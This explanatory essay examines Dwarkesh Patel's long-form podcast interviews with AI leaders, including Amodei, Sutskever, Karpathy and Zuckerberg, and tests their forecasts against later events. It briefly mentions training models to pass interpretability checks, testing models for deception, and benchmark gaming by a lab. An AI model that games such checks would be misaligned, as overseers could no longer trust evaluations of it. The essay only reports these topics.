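# Dwarkesh Patel's long-form interviews with AI leaders and what they reveal

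## Patel, the podcast and the case for long technical interviews

Dwarkesh Patel is an Indian-born writer who lives in San Francisco and hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, a series of long-form interviews about artificial intelligence, history, science and economics. A long-form interview usually lasts one to several hours, and the host publishes it nearly whole, often with a transcript. Patel's guests have included the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, as well as researchers and historians few people had heard of.

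Patel's way of working implies that a host who prepares for a week and then talks for two hours can draw out how AI leaders reason, while a short interview or a prepared statement mostly gives their conclusions. He does not seem to have argued for this in any one place. Readers have to piece the argument together from what he has said about his job over several years, and some of those remarks count against it.

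### From The Lunar Society to AI

Patel started the show in 2020 as a computer science student at the University of Texas at Austin. According to *The future belongs to those who prepare like Dwarkesh Patel* (2024), a profile on the website of the financial technology company Mercury, he emailed the economist Bryan Caplan to praise his book *The Case Against Education*. Caplan replied, and Patel invited him onto a podcast that did not yet have a name. He then spent a week reading everything that might be relevant. Caplan enjoyed the conversation enough to recommend Patel to the economist Tyler Cowen, who also became an early guest.

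Patel eventually named the podcast The Lunar Society, after an eighteenth-century Birmingham club whose members included James Watt and Joseph Priestley. He explains in *The mission* that he dropped the name because people kept mistaking the podcast for a cryptocurrency show. An early listener, Anil Varanasi, gave him $10,000 to work on the podcast for six months after college. In *Dwarkesh Podcast Progress Update* (2024), Patel recalled being "2 months away from quitting the podcast for 2 years."

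The podcast turned toward AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the spring of 2023 Patel interviewed Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had just called for a halt to training larger models. By early 2024 AI was the show's unifying theme, even in episodes about history. Patel told TIME, for its profile *Dwarkesh Patel* (2024), that thinking about AI means asking "what will a future society of different kinds of beings look like?", a question that involves almost every subject.

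The audience grew quickly. In December 2025, Mercury's *Dwarkesh Patel's lessons for founders* (2025) reported that the show had over one million YouTube subscribers, and a year later Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous agents* reported more than 1.4 million. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer episode from March 2025, Patel credited at least half of the show's growth to YouTube Shorts, which are clips of about a minute. So a good part of the audience first saw these conversations as short clips, the format his long interviews are meant to improve on.

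Guests on the AI episodes use several terms without defining them. Scaling means improving AI by using larger models, more data and more computing power. Alignment means making an AI system do what its developers and users intend. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results instead of showing it examples to imitate. Continual learning is the ability to keep learning from experience after training, as an employee does on the job. Releasing a model with open weights means publishing its learned parameters so that anyone can download and run it.

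AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the least clearly defined of these terms. Roughly, it is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, but speakers define it differently, and a forecast means little without the speaker's definition. Patel told the writer and entrepreneur Dan Shipper in 2024 that AGI arrives when AI "can replace a remote worker." His timeline, or estimate of when that would happen, ranged from a one-in-four chance by 2029 to a three-in-four chance by 2050. His view has since changed considerably, and he now interviews guests while holding a public position of his own. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) defended his expectation that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond the best human experts, will arrive by 2030.

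### A week of preparation

Patel (2026) gives the fullest description of his method in *How I prep for interviews*. He says he spends about a week on each guest and begins by working out what to read. For a historian or a scientist, this is slow but simple, because he can read the guest's books and papers and write down questions as he goes. AI is harder because the topics that interest him most have no introductory textbook. Before Sutskever's second appearance, he would ideally have known what Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence, was working on, but then he would have had less reason to hold the interview. Before talking to Elon Musk about data centers in orbit, he built spreadsheet models and read papers on radiators and sun-synchronous orbits. He later turned his notes from this research into a blog post.

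Then he reads, and finds out what he doesn't understand. His best example comes from preparing to interview Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. In ordinary deep learning, developers show a model an example with a known answer and compute a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output was. The loss is a formula in the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, so developers can use calculus to find how much a small change in each weight would change the loss. This calculation is called backpropagation, and training uses it to move each weight in the direction that reduces the loss. In reinforcement learning, the score, or reward, comes from outside the model, such as a win or loss in a game or whether a program passes its tests. No formula connects a given weight to that reward, so it is not obvious what there is to differentiate. Patel had been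 reading for days before he noticed that he could not explain how the training worked.

He does not give the solution, but a standard one is short. The model assigns each possible action *a* a probability π(*a*), calculated from its weights. The average reward is the sum, over all actions, of π(*a*) × R(*a*), where R(*a*) is the reward for that action. The weights affect π(*a*) but not R(*a*), so the gradient of the average reward equals the average of R(*a*) × ∇log π(*a*). In other words, the method lets the model act, then makes the action it took more likely in proportion to the reward. Suppose a model finds the right answer one time in five and earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the simplest version of the method, four attempts in five change nothing, and the fifth makes the right answer slightly more likely.

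The reward measures the whole attempt and doesn't show which step earned it, which is a serious problem if the attempt took a thousand steps. Interviewers will probably ask whether reinforcement learning is promising unless they understand this problem well enough to ask a guest how a company plans to train models on tasks that last for weeks.

Much of the week goes on smaller confusions of this kind. Patel puts them to language models, asking why something is so, what he should read about it, or what a baffling paragraph means. When Shipper watched him prepare in 2024, Patel was loading a guest's books and papers into Anthropic's model Claude and using it to work out whether he had found a blind spot in the guest's thinking or was merely confused. If Claude had no good answer, the question went on the list for the guest. (Models have improved a great deal since then, so fewer questions should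 now pass that filter.)

Patel makes flashcards to remember what he learns, and a program quizzes him on them at intervals over years. He started after noticing how little he remembered of subjects he had once known well, which he calls "kind of tragic." He also writes a "hot take," a short statement of his own view, and either publishes it or explains it to a friend, because trying to connect the evidence shows him where the gaps are. He values building things himself most. To prepare for a talk with an AI researcher, he can code the algorithm they will discuss. He told Mercury that before his first interview with Sutskever, he implemented a transformer, the design behind modern language models. When coding wouldn't help, he makes a spreadsheet or writes a blog post instead.

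Patel's preparation time is less clear than the show's reputation suggests. He has said at different times that he spends one week, two weeks, or one to two weeks preparing. In 2024 he also admitted that less than half of his to-do list that week involved reading or writing. The rest was advertisements, editing and logistics, and he said that without those tasks he could record two episodes a week. His actual reading time per guest was therefore well under two weeks. It was still far more than the single day he thinks many popular hosts spend, and he bases his case on that comparison.

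### Choosing guests and questioning them

Patel picks guests by the same standard, which he described as whether he "would learn a lot by spending two weeks preparing." He turns down most of the people who ask to come on, including influential ones. He gives little weight to fame because, by his figures, his audience hardly cares about it. His most popular guest by far is Sarah Paine, a historian at the Naval War College whom the public barely knew before he interviewed her. In a ranking he gave from memory in 2025, the heads of AI laboratories came well down the list. Finding suitable guests is now his main bottleneck, and in *Hiring scouts to help me find guests* (January 2026) he offered $100 an hour to part-time scouts, who would also help him assemble reading lists.

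This is slightly at odds with the claim about AI leaders, because the rule favors people who have published a lot and given few interviews. The heads of AI companies usually give interviews constantly and keep their most interesting work secret. The method may suit Paine better than it suits Mark Zuckerberg, so her success is weak evidence about his episodes.

Patel writes that the podcast has trained him to avoid making assertions and "to invite my guest to make a point," which he can then challenge or clarify. This order helps because guests can easily agree with a view the host states first, but have to defend a claim of their own. Patel often challenges them with a counterexample. He told Mercury that experts know at once why his question is naive but forget they hold the intuition behind that judgment, and that a counterexample gets them to state it.

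Patel needs opinions of his own to draw on when he objects to a guest's claims. He compares this to watching Roger Federer, whose skill is visible when he rallies against a decent player but not when he hits a ball against a wall. He also thinks his AI interviews became far better after he wrote an essay on whether scaling would continue to work.

He seldom stops a guest to explain terms for the audience. He became more committed to this approach in 2024, after interviewing two friends, the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken. Patel warned them after recording that the episode might be too technical to be popular. It went viral and drew a larger audience than the previous two episodes, both with famous chief executives. Patel concluded in a post that listeners learn well by immersion, and that backing up to explain is "annoying and patronizing." One reader strongly disagreed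 in a reply, saying he had no time for immersion and liked hearing experts describe the basics. The reader has a point about access, and some listeners wrote their own explanatory posts and flashcards for that episode. But Patel's approach has a clear advantage for drawing out a guest's reasoning, because a request to explain the basics is the easiest question for a practiced speaker and can take up ten minutes.

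### The argument, premise by premise

Put together, the case for the method runs like this:

1. Specific technical questions are hard to meet with rehearsed answers.
2. A long conversation leaves room for follow-up questions: questions that respond to the answer just given and ask for a mechanism, a number or the resolution of a contradiction.
3. A host who knows the technical material can spot an evasion.
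4. Therefore a long interview with a well-prepared host shows more of how a guest reasons than a short interview or a prepared statement does.

Patel states about half of this argument himself. He says he looks for questions "specific enough to elicit concrete insight from the guest," which covers most of premise 1, though the part about rehearsed answers is an inference. He explicitly credits good follow-ups to preparation, not length. "If you do more prep, you have better follow-ups," he told Mercury. As an example, he described remembering an obscure footnote in a paper by the geneticist David Reich mid-conversation and using it to move the discussion to the evolutionary timeline of the human genome. The claim that length also matters is an inference from his practice. Three episodes he released between December 2025 and February 2026 ran from an hour and fifty minutes to two hours and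 fifty minutes.

Patel's own statements give premise 3 the least support. He told Mercury that he has sometimes thought about a subtopic more than the guest had, which would help him notice when an answer is thin because the guest has not thought about the question. Noticing that a guest is avoiding a question is a different skill, and he does not claim to be good at it. He also does not present the conclusion as his purpose. He has described the podcast as a way for him to learn from the guest, and "only incidentally for the audience."

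Patel has also raised fundamental doubts about long technical interviews. In an essay from late 2025, he complained that as AI companies grow more secretive, the best people are in no position to explain their thinking clearly. He thought his interview with the researcher Andrej Karpathy was so good because Karpathy had nothing to sell and could talk freely, and he knew of no one else of that standing in the same position. He added that some of his favorite questions "simply can't be answered extemporaneously by any human being on the planet," since they need hours or days of calculation. This is a problem for premise 1, because a question too specific for a rehearsed answer can also be too hard for an honest guest to answer on the spot, and the two kinds of failure may look much the same on tape. Patel responded by putting more of his effort into essays.

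### Reasoning or message?

The main objection to long interviews is that a skilled guest can stay on message for hours. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), warned that Huang was "doubtless talking his agenda and book", that is, promoting what he stood to profit from. Such promotion is part of a chief executive's job, and a follow-up question that would unsettle a professor may be one that a company head has already heard from investors, regulators and staff. A two-hour interview gives that person more time to persuade as well as more time to slip. Technical detail can even help them persuade, because it makes them sound candid.

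I think the objection succeeds against any blanket version of the claim, since a two-hour recording doesn't establish whether the guest was thinking aloud. Particular answers may still show reasoning, but we need a way to tell which ones do. The four tests below are this reference's own, not Patel's.

An answer counts for more if it names a mechanism or a number that someone could check. "Error falls by a predictable amount each time we multiply the computing power by ten" is more informative than "models will keep getting better" because it makes a specific claim that could turn out to be false. This is the weakest of the tests, since a press office can prepare numbers too.

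An answer is better evidence when it goes against the speaker's interest, as when a chip seller concedes that customers may soon need fewer chips. But that interest can be hard to identify. The head of an AI company who calls the technology dangerous is also telling investors that it is powerful, so a warning that seems to hurt the company may actually help it.

Follow-up questions also help show whether a guest is reasoning or delivering a message. A guest who is reasoning can usually add a step, give an example, narrow the claim or admit that the objection has merit, while one delivering a message tends to reword it or change the subject. Silence is harder to interpret, because an employee bound by confidentiality and an executive dodging a contradiction may both decline to go on.

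Finally, the answer should fit what the speaker later does. If an executive says that a certain result would make the company slow down, and that result arrives, what the company does next is better evidence than anything in the transcript. A mismatch still needs careful interpretation, because people change their minds for good reasons and companies overrule their own leaders. Readers can compare a forecast from 2023 with three years of conduct, but there is almost none yet to compare with an answer from the autumn of 2026.

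## Interviews about research and forecasts: Amodei, Legg, Hassabis, Sutskever and Karpathy

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a forecast on Patel's podcast in August 2023 that can now be checked against more than three years of events. He rarely gave interviews then, and told Patel he was proud of keeping a low profile. They talked for almost two hours.

### Amodei in 2023

In *The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, Patel opened by asking Amodei why scaling works. "We still don't know," Amodei said. He guessed that models first learn the most common patterns in language, such as which parts of speech follow which, and that each tenfold increase in scale lets them learn more of the long tail of rarer ones. That would explain why models keep improving, but not why they improve so smoothly.

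Patel asked Amodei whether he could predict when a particular ability would appear. Amodei said he mostly couldn't. Researchers could predict the loss, sometimes to several significant figures, but not when a model would learn arithmetic. Patel then asked him to "dumb it down" and explain what has happened inside a model that suddenly knows how to add. Amodei didn't know, but he had seen that the probability a model gives to the right answer climbs from one in a million to one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 long before the model gets the sum right. The probability rises steadily even though a count of correct answers shows a sudden jump.

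The follow-up questions had taken him from admitting he didn't know to making a claim that other researchers could test. They also led him to explain why he had told the US Senate a week earlier that AI might enable large-scale biological attacks within two to three years. Models mostly failed at the hard steps of such an attack but sometimes got them right, and he expected their success rate to rise as it had for addition.

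Other follow-ups produced no further detail. Amodei expected no shortage of training data but said he shouldn't go into the details. When Patel guessed that he meant images and video, Amodei replied only that there were many ways to do it.

Patel asked Amodei what concretely happens when a company aligns a model, and Amodei said nobody knew. Fine-tuning, the later training that shapes a model's behavior, leaves dangerous knowledge in place and teaches the model not to output it. He put his hopes in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a network is computing by examining its internal parts. He compared it to an X-ray and said developers should never train a model to pass this check, because the check would then no longer be independent.

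Patel wasn't convinced that understanding small circuits would show whether a model would try to kill us. He said economists can study restaurants, tourism and bakeries one by one and still not know whether a recession is coming. Amodei then made a weaker claim, that researchers might spot broad warning signs without understanding every detail, as a brain scan can predict psychopathy better than chance. He wasn't sure even this was possible.

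Anthropic specializes in interpretability and benefits when people think the field is necessary, so these admissions did Amodei little harm. His answer about security is better evidence of candor. Patel asked whether Anthropic could stop a state from stealing the weights of Claude 2, its best model at the time. Amodei hedged at first, then said that if the theft were a state's top priority, "they would succeed."

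He also compared alignment to learning to juggle five balls when you can manage three, and objected to treating it as a single problem that someone will one day solve, like the Riemann hypothesis. The comparison has held up well. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, appeared in November 2026, and alignment methods are still imperfect.

Amodei's main forecast was that within two or three years, someone might talk to a model for an hour and find it much like "a generally well educated human." This was narrower than the forecast's reputation, because he kept it separate from the points at which models would become existentially dangerous, take over most AI research or transform the economy. Patel asked how a model could pass for an educated person without being able to do that person's job. Amodei answered that speeding up research means helping the thousand best experts, which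 takes more than beating the average person at everything. He added that companies need time to fit a new tool into their work.

When they met again in February 2026, Patel told Amodei that the forecast had been right but felt unsatisfying, because Patel had expected such a system to automate much of white-collar work. In 2023, Amodei had described exactly this gap between the forecast system and that level of automation, but only because Patel asked him about it.

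The biological forecast has been less accurate. In May 2025 Anthropic did add stronger safeguards to a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. But in February 2026, two and a half years after his warning, Amodei still spoke of a risk that "has not emerged yet."

### Amodei's return

The title of the second interview, *We are near the end of the exponential*, refers to Amodei's view that AI was close to what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center." He was not predicting that progress would stop, and he told Patel later in the conversation that models would keep getting smarter. He was 90% confident that AI would reach that level within ten years, and had a hunch, at roughly even odds, that it would take one to three.

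Patel got the shorter estimate by asking about a job he knows, video editing. He asked when he would have no preference between a human editor who had worked for him for six months and an AI that had done the same. Amodei first talked about computer use, coding and the length of text a model can handle, and gave a date only after Patel asked again.

On coding, Amodei said that some Anthropic engineers no longer wrote any code. Patel cited a study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI tools but were about 20% less productive. Amodei replied that the gains at Anthropic were unambiguous, and that a company under such commercial pressure had no time to fool itself. Patel then asked why, if the tools helped so much, the company with the best coding model never kept its lead. Amodei put the total speed-up at perhaps 15% to 20%, compared with 5% six months earlier.

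That is a modest figure from someone who sells coding tools. It also fits Amdahl's law, which he cited: the gain from speeding up one part of a job is limited by that part's share of the total time. If writing code takes a fifth of a researcher's time and AI makes it instant, the whole job gets done 25% faster.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, reported that Amodei had admitted in the same exchange that his company struggles to balance safety with profits. Amodei did call the pressure to survive while keeping Anthropic's values "just incredible," but he said this while arguing that coding tools work.

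Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic wasn't buying far more computing power if it expected a "country of geniuses" so soon. Amodei answered that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year to roughly $10 billion, and would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if that growth continued. But companies have to reserve data centers a year or two ahead. If Anthropic committed to spending $1 trillion a year on computing and its revenue came to only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt.

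Patel pressed this point for half an hour. He suggested that he and Amodei must mean different things by "a country of geniuses", since he would happily buy $5 trillion of computing to run one. He also said that Amodei's views seemed compatible with a ten-year wait. Amodei rejected that, saying he was fairly sure about the technology but less sure how soon revenue would follow. He said he found it hard to imagine AI revenue not reaching trillions of dollars before 2030.

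The reply is sound, because a company can sincerely expect something in two years and still refuse a bet that would ruin the company if it took three. For the same reason, Anthropic's spending is poor evidence of what Amodei believes about timelines.

In 2023 Amodei said Anthropic would support decisions by companies or governments to scale more slowly. In February 2026 he wanted laws to begin with transparency and to tighten quickly if the dangers became clear, perhaps that same year. He called for a slowdown that September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

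So this was not a sudden change of view. But that February Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, as the organizers of a critical statement from the Center for AI Safety pointed out. Amodei seems to favor slowing down when competitors have to slow down too. That position is coherent, because a company that pauses alone gives its rivals the lead, and it is also the position that would best suit a leading company.

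### Legg and Hassabis

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told Patel in October 2023 that he saw even odds of AGI by about 2028, an estimate he had held for more than a decade. He defined AGI as a machine that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can. When Patel asked how anyone would know it had arrived, Legg said no single test would settle it. He wanted a broad set of tests, followed by a period in which people tried and failed to find an ordinary mental task the machine couldn't do. Many forecasts lack a usable criterion like this for judging whether they have come true.

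Legg wanted AI systems to reason explicitly about the ethics of each option before acting, to make them safe. Developers would tell the system which principles to apply and keep checking its reasoning. This approach leaves open what happens if the system understands the principles but doesn't follow them.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, appeared on Patel's podcast in February 2024. He wanted to add search to language models, like the search in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing itself and looking ahead through possible moves. Patel asked how much computation this would take. Hassabis answered that a better model needs less search. Traditional chess engines examine millions of positions per move, he said, while AlphaZero examines tens of thousands. He thought success would be harder to define outside games, where no rule determines a winner.

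Five months later DeepMind presented AlphaProof, which combined a language model with AlphaZero's method and used a proof checker to confirm when it had solved a problem. It helped reach silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. On safety, Hassabis discussed testing for deception and studying powerful systems in secure sandboxes. That May, Google DeepMind published a framework setting out which dangerous abilities it would test for.

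### Sutskever before and after leaving OpenAI

When Patel first interviewed Ilya Sutskever in March 2023, many of his follow-up questions didn't get specific answers. Sutskever wouldn't say how long AGI would take. He expected algorithms to bring "some" improvement, and when Patel asked whether that was a lot or a little, he said there was only one way to find out. Patel remarked that "everything is promising" after Sutskever called two different ways to build larger systems very promising.

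Sutskever was much more open about theory. Patel suggested that a model trained to predict human text could only ever match humans. Sutskever disagreed, arguing that to predict what people write, a model has to learn about the thoughts and feelings that led them to write it. He said it could then work out what a wiser person than any in its data would do. When Patel asked where that insight would come from, Sutskever said it would come from the data of regular people.

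Sutskever was running Safe Superintelligence by November 2025, when he told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said companies had liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to spend money. But training data is finite, and he no longer believed that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. He had already expressed some of these doubts in 2023, when he said that the existing approach would go "really, really far," but that data would run out and that AGI would probably need something more.

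Sutskever's main complaint was that models generalize far worse than people do. They score very well on tests, but when asked to fix a bug, they introduce a second one and later bring back the first. He suspected that companies were designing their reinforcement learning around those same tests. Patel asked whether the remedy was a wider range of training tasks or a better way of learning from each one. Sutskever compared models to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours. Another student who does well after only 100 hours will probably have the better career, he said. When Patel asked what the second student had before those 100 hours, Sutskever said he thought they had "it."

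Sutskever was more specific about value functions, which estimate partway through a task how well it is going. A single reward at the end doesn't show which step earned it, a problem Patel had come across while preparing to interview Sutton. If a model gives up on an approach after a thousand steps, a value function can lower the score of the decision to try it without waiting for a final answer. Patel objected that the Chinese company DeepSeek had suggested such estimates might be too hard to learn. Sutskever replied that this showed a "lack of faith in deep learning," which expresses confidence but doesn't answer the objection.

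Then Patel asked how training would have to change for models to learn as people do. Sutskever said he had many opinions about this, but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely." He described Safe Superintelligence's technical approach only as different. He said $3 billion might be enough to test it because larger rivals spend much of their money on serving customers and building products. When Patel pointed out that, by public estimates, OpenAI spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, Sutskever said it depended on how the company used the money.

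He therefore explained his diagnosis in the interview but not his remedy, so outsiders can't judge whether the remedy is any good. He said more about strategy. He had founded the company to build superintelligence without releasing products along the way, but over the past year he had come to think it more important to release AI gradually, because people can't imagine powerful AI until they see it. This change of view weakens the case for the company's original plan.

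Sutskever expected it to take 5 to 20 years to build a system that learns as well as a person, and thought current methods would "go some distance and then peter out." Those methods haven't petered out so far. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the evaluator METR estimated that the software tasks AI completes half the time had grown from those that take a skilled person about an hour, in March 2025, to those that take as much as 27 hours.

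He did better on politics, predicting that fierce competitors would begin to cooperate on safety as AI came to feel powerful. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Hassabis, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown.

### Karpathy's decade

Patel interviewed Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, in October 2025, after Karpathy had said that this would be the decade of AI agents, not the year. In the interview, *AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy explained that by an agent he meant something like an employee or an intern. He said such a system would need to use a computer well and remember what people told it, and that current models couldn't do either properly. When Patel asked why that would take ten years and not one or fifty, Karpathy said he was relying on intuition from about 15 years of watching predictions succeed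 and fail: "If I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me."

Karpathy had not calculated the number, but he did have evidence, which he gave when Patel asked for an example. He had just written nanochat, a compact program for building a chatbot from scratch, and had found coding agents little help. He had written his own routine for coordinating eight chips, and the models kept trying to replace it with the standard one. Patel pointed out that people who expect an intelligence explosion expect AI to automate AI research, yet the models were failing at unusual research code. Karpathy agreed that this was why his timelines were longer.

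Karpathy was blunter about reinforcement learning, which he called "terrible," though better than what came before. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a math problem and three reach the right answer. Training then reinforces every step of those three, including the wrong turns. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw," since the only feedback on a long attempt is whether the final answer was right. A person would go back over the work and ask which parts had helped. Karpathy said he had seen papers on attempts to do something similar with models. Sutskever made much the same criticism on the show a month later. Their agreement lends the criticism some weight because they had different things to promote.

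Karpathy's timeline spread more widely than his reasoning. Fortune (2025) reported on the interview that he had "sent shockwaves through the tech world" and put AGI "at least a decade away," but in the transcript he says "about a decade." Simon Willison (2025), in *AGI is still a decade away*, praised the conversation as "extremely high signal" and noticed that much of the disagreement came from definitions. Willison had just accepted 2025 as the year of agents, but he didn't require an agent to resemble an employee. Karpathy, who thought ten years should sound fast, soon clarified on X that his timelines were five to ten times longer than those he heard at San Francisco parties, but still optimistic compared with the skeptics'.

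He also expected AGI to blend into the economy's usual growth of about 2% a year. He sees AI as a continuation of computing, along with compilers and search engines, none of which produced a visible jump in growth. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz found this indefensible because it partly denied the premise of AGI and partly ignored its consequences. The objection is strong because if software can do an employee's job, companies can add workers as fast as they can add chips. Anyone who still expects 2% growth has to explain what else would hold the economy back.

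Patel pressed the point by distinguishing tools that help programmers from systems that replace them, and by arguing that AGI would supply labor itself. When Karpathy doubted that growth could jump, Patel brought up the Industrial Revolution. Karpathy mostly returned to the historical pattern, so his answer remained thin despite good follow-up questions.

Karpathy's forecast of a decade now looks long. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, which is close to his standard. In the month of his interview, the best agent produced work at least as good as a professional's on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic reported 41.3% in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). His point about research has weakened too. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn found that Claude Opus 5.5 chose AI experiments more efficiently than the best of 24 human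 experts on each task.

Karpathy's own habits changed even sooner. In January 2026 he wrote that he had typed most of his code himself in November, but that agents wrote about 80% of it in December. However, neither freelance projects nor coding sessions show whether an AI can learn a job over six months, which was a large part of his argument.

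## Interviews about business and policy: Zuckerberg, Nadella and Huang

Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg had something to launch each time he came on the podcast. Patel's first interview with him, *Mark Zuckerberg*, came out in April 2024, the day Meta released two Llama 3 models with open weights. The second came out a year later, in a week when Meta also held a conference for Llama developers and reported its earnings, as Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI* mentions.

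### Zuckerberg on giving models away

Patel asked whether Zuckerberg would still give a model away if it had cost $10 billion to develop. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," Zuckerberg said. He gave the example of Meta's server designs. After Meta published them, other companies adopted them, suppliers built for the common design, and Meta saved billions as hardware got cheaper. He said that if outsiders worked out how to run Llama 10% more cheaply, a company spending tens of billions of dollars on AI would save billions. He also resented Apple and Google for deciding what Meta could put in its phone apps, and didn't want a few AI companies to have the same power over it.

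These reasons are self-interested, which makes them easier to believe, but they stop applying if circumstances change. Zuckerberg acknowledged that releasing the model would be a harder decision if it became "more of the product itself."

Zuckerberg was vaguer about safety. He said he hadn't promised to release everything, and would stop if a model's abilities changed so much that releasing it would be irresponsible. When Patel asked what change he had in mind, Zuckerberg said it was hard to answer in the abstract, and that what mattered was whether Meta could mitigate the harm. Patel objected that anyone who has a model's weights can train the safeguards out of it, and asked what would happen if someone showed the model a failed smallpox culture and asked what to change.

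Zuckerberg agreed, then turned to the danger of one institution having far stronger AI than everyone else. Patel asked by what mechanism open models would stop someone from causing mayhem. Zuckerberg answered that a weak AI would struggle to hack a system protected by a stronger one. When Patel asked whether bioweapons work that way, Zuckerberg said he didn't know that everything did, and suggested leaving some knowledge out of training. The follow-ups exposed a gap in his case, because a country can't be vaccinated as quickly as a company can patch software.

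Patel also wanted Meta to write down in advance which findings would stop a release. Zuckerberg called this a fair point, then said Meta was concentrating on present harms such as fraud. Meta published such a document, its *Frontier AI Framework*, in February 2025, saying it would not release a model it judged high-risk for cyberattacks or for chemical and biological attacks. Meta and other companies had promised governments such frameworks in May 2024, so Patel's question probably wasn't why Meta published one.

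Meta released its largest Llama 3 model with open weights in July 2024. A year later, in the public letter *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source." This is consistent with his earlier interview, in which Patel got him to state two conditions on open releases, one about safety and one about business. The letter cited safety, but Meta would also release fewer models openly if it had come to see them as its product. Outsiders can't tell which condition prompted the caution.

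Zuckerberg's remarks about energy have held up best. He expected companies to run short of power before they ran short of money, because permits and transmission lines take years. Big data centers drew 50 to 150 megawatts at the time, and he said someone would build a one-gigawatt center, but not within a year. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) that the largest one in operation had 946 megawatts of IT power.

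### Most of whose code?

In his second interview with Patel, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta was building coding and research agents to improve Llama. He guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code "going toward these efforts." This is a narrower forecast than the episode's title, which says that AI will write most of Meta's code in 18 months. He meant an agent that takes a goal, runs tests and writes better code than a very good engineer on the team, not autocomplete.

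That period ended in October 2026. By then, the first part of the forecast had come true for other developers, including Karpathy and some of Anthropic's engineers. This makes the forecast plausible for Meta, but only Meta's own records could confirm it. The share of code an agent writes also doesn't show whether the agent is better than a very good engineer.

Patel asked why Zuckerberg bothered with personal assistants if he expected superintelligence. Zuckerberg replied with an example from Meta's advertising team, which had tried to automate its experiments. The team already had more good ideas than it could test, because each test needs hundreds of thousands or millions of users. An AI that proposes more ideas helps only if its ideas are better than the best ones already waiting. This limit on testing is a reason to doubt the fastest forecasts of AI progress, which many of Meta's competitors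 were promoting.

Zuckerberg was less frank about benchmarks, though he seemed just as open. Patel asked why Llama 4 Maverick ranked 35th on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. Zuckerberg said such rankings were easy to game, and that his team could fairly easily tune a version to come near the top. Patel didn't bring up that Meta had already done this. Earlier that month, it had advertised a second-place ranking won by a specially tuned version that it hadn't released.

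### Fewer than three friends

The best-known minute of the interview began when Patel asked how to make sure people's relationships with AI are healthy. Zuckerberg said people usually know what is valuable to them, and that many already used Meta's assistant to prepare for hard conversations with a partner or boss. He said the average American has fewer than three friends and wants about 15. He raised the question of whether AI would replace in-person contact and said "the answer to that is probably not," because physical connection is better when people can have it. But he added that many people are lonelier than they would like to be, and that society would find the words to explain why AI companions are valuable.

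The headline of 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Thinks You Don't Have Enough Friends* went on to call his chatbots "the answer." Marcus (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg says don't worry about loneliness epidemic*, wrote more mildly that chatbots could help make up for missing friends, but the headline had Zuckerberg saying he could "just recreate all your friends in AI," though he said nothing like that. The statistics blog FlowingData (2025) quoted the passage at length, including the "probably not."

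The full exchange therefore reflects only slightly better on Zuckerberg than the headlines did. He still presented AI companions as a partial remedy for loneliness while launching an AI app, and he gave no source for the number of friends he cited.

Patel's published transcript isn't a perfect record either. In the clip that circulated on Twitter, as transcribed in Grabien's *Mark Zuckerberg on AI*, Zuckerberg says, "The average American, I think, has, I think it's fewer than three friends." Patel's edited version drops both uses of "I think," which makes Zuckerberg sound more confident than he does in the clip.

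Some of the criticism was aimed at Patel. 404 Media said he had asked "layup questions," and SFist (2025), a San Francisco news site, said he hadn't pressed Zuckerberg "with a single difficult question." That criticism is wrong about the interview as a whole, since Patel also asked about Llama's restrictive license and a $25 million legal settlement with President Trump, but it is fairer about this passage. Patel's next remark began with praise for Meta's new glasses. He doubted that TikTok users are happy with their time there and worried about people getting "reward-hacked" by technology, but Zuckerberg could answer by talking about the design of the glasses. Patel never asked what evidence would show that AI companions were replacing friends, or about the companions already on Meta's platforms, which 404 Media called deceptive and harmful.

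Two months later, Fortune (2025) asked Meta to respond to the head of the dating app Hinge, who had compared AI companions to junk food. A spokesperson pointed to what Zuckerberg had said on Patel's podcast, using the long interview as a prepared statement.

### Nadella and the growth test

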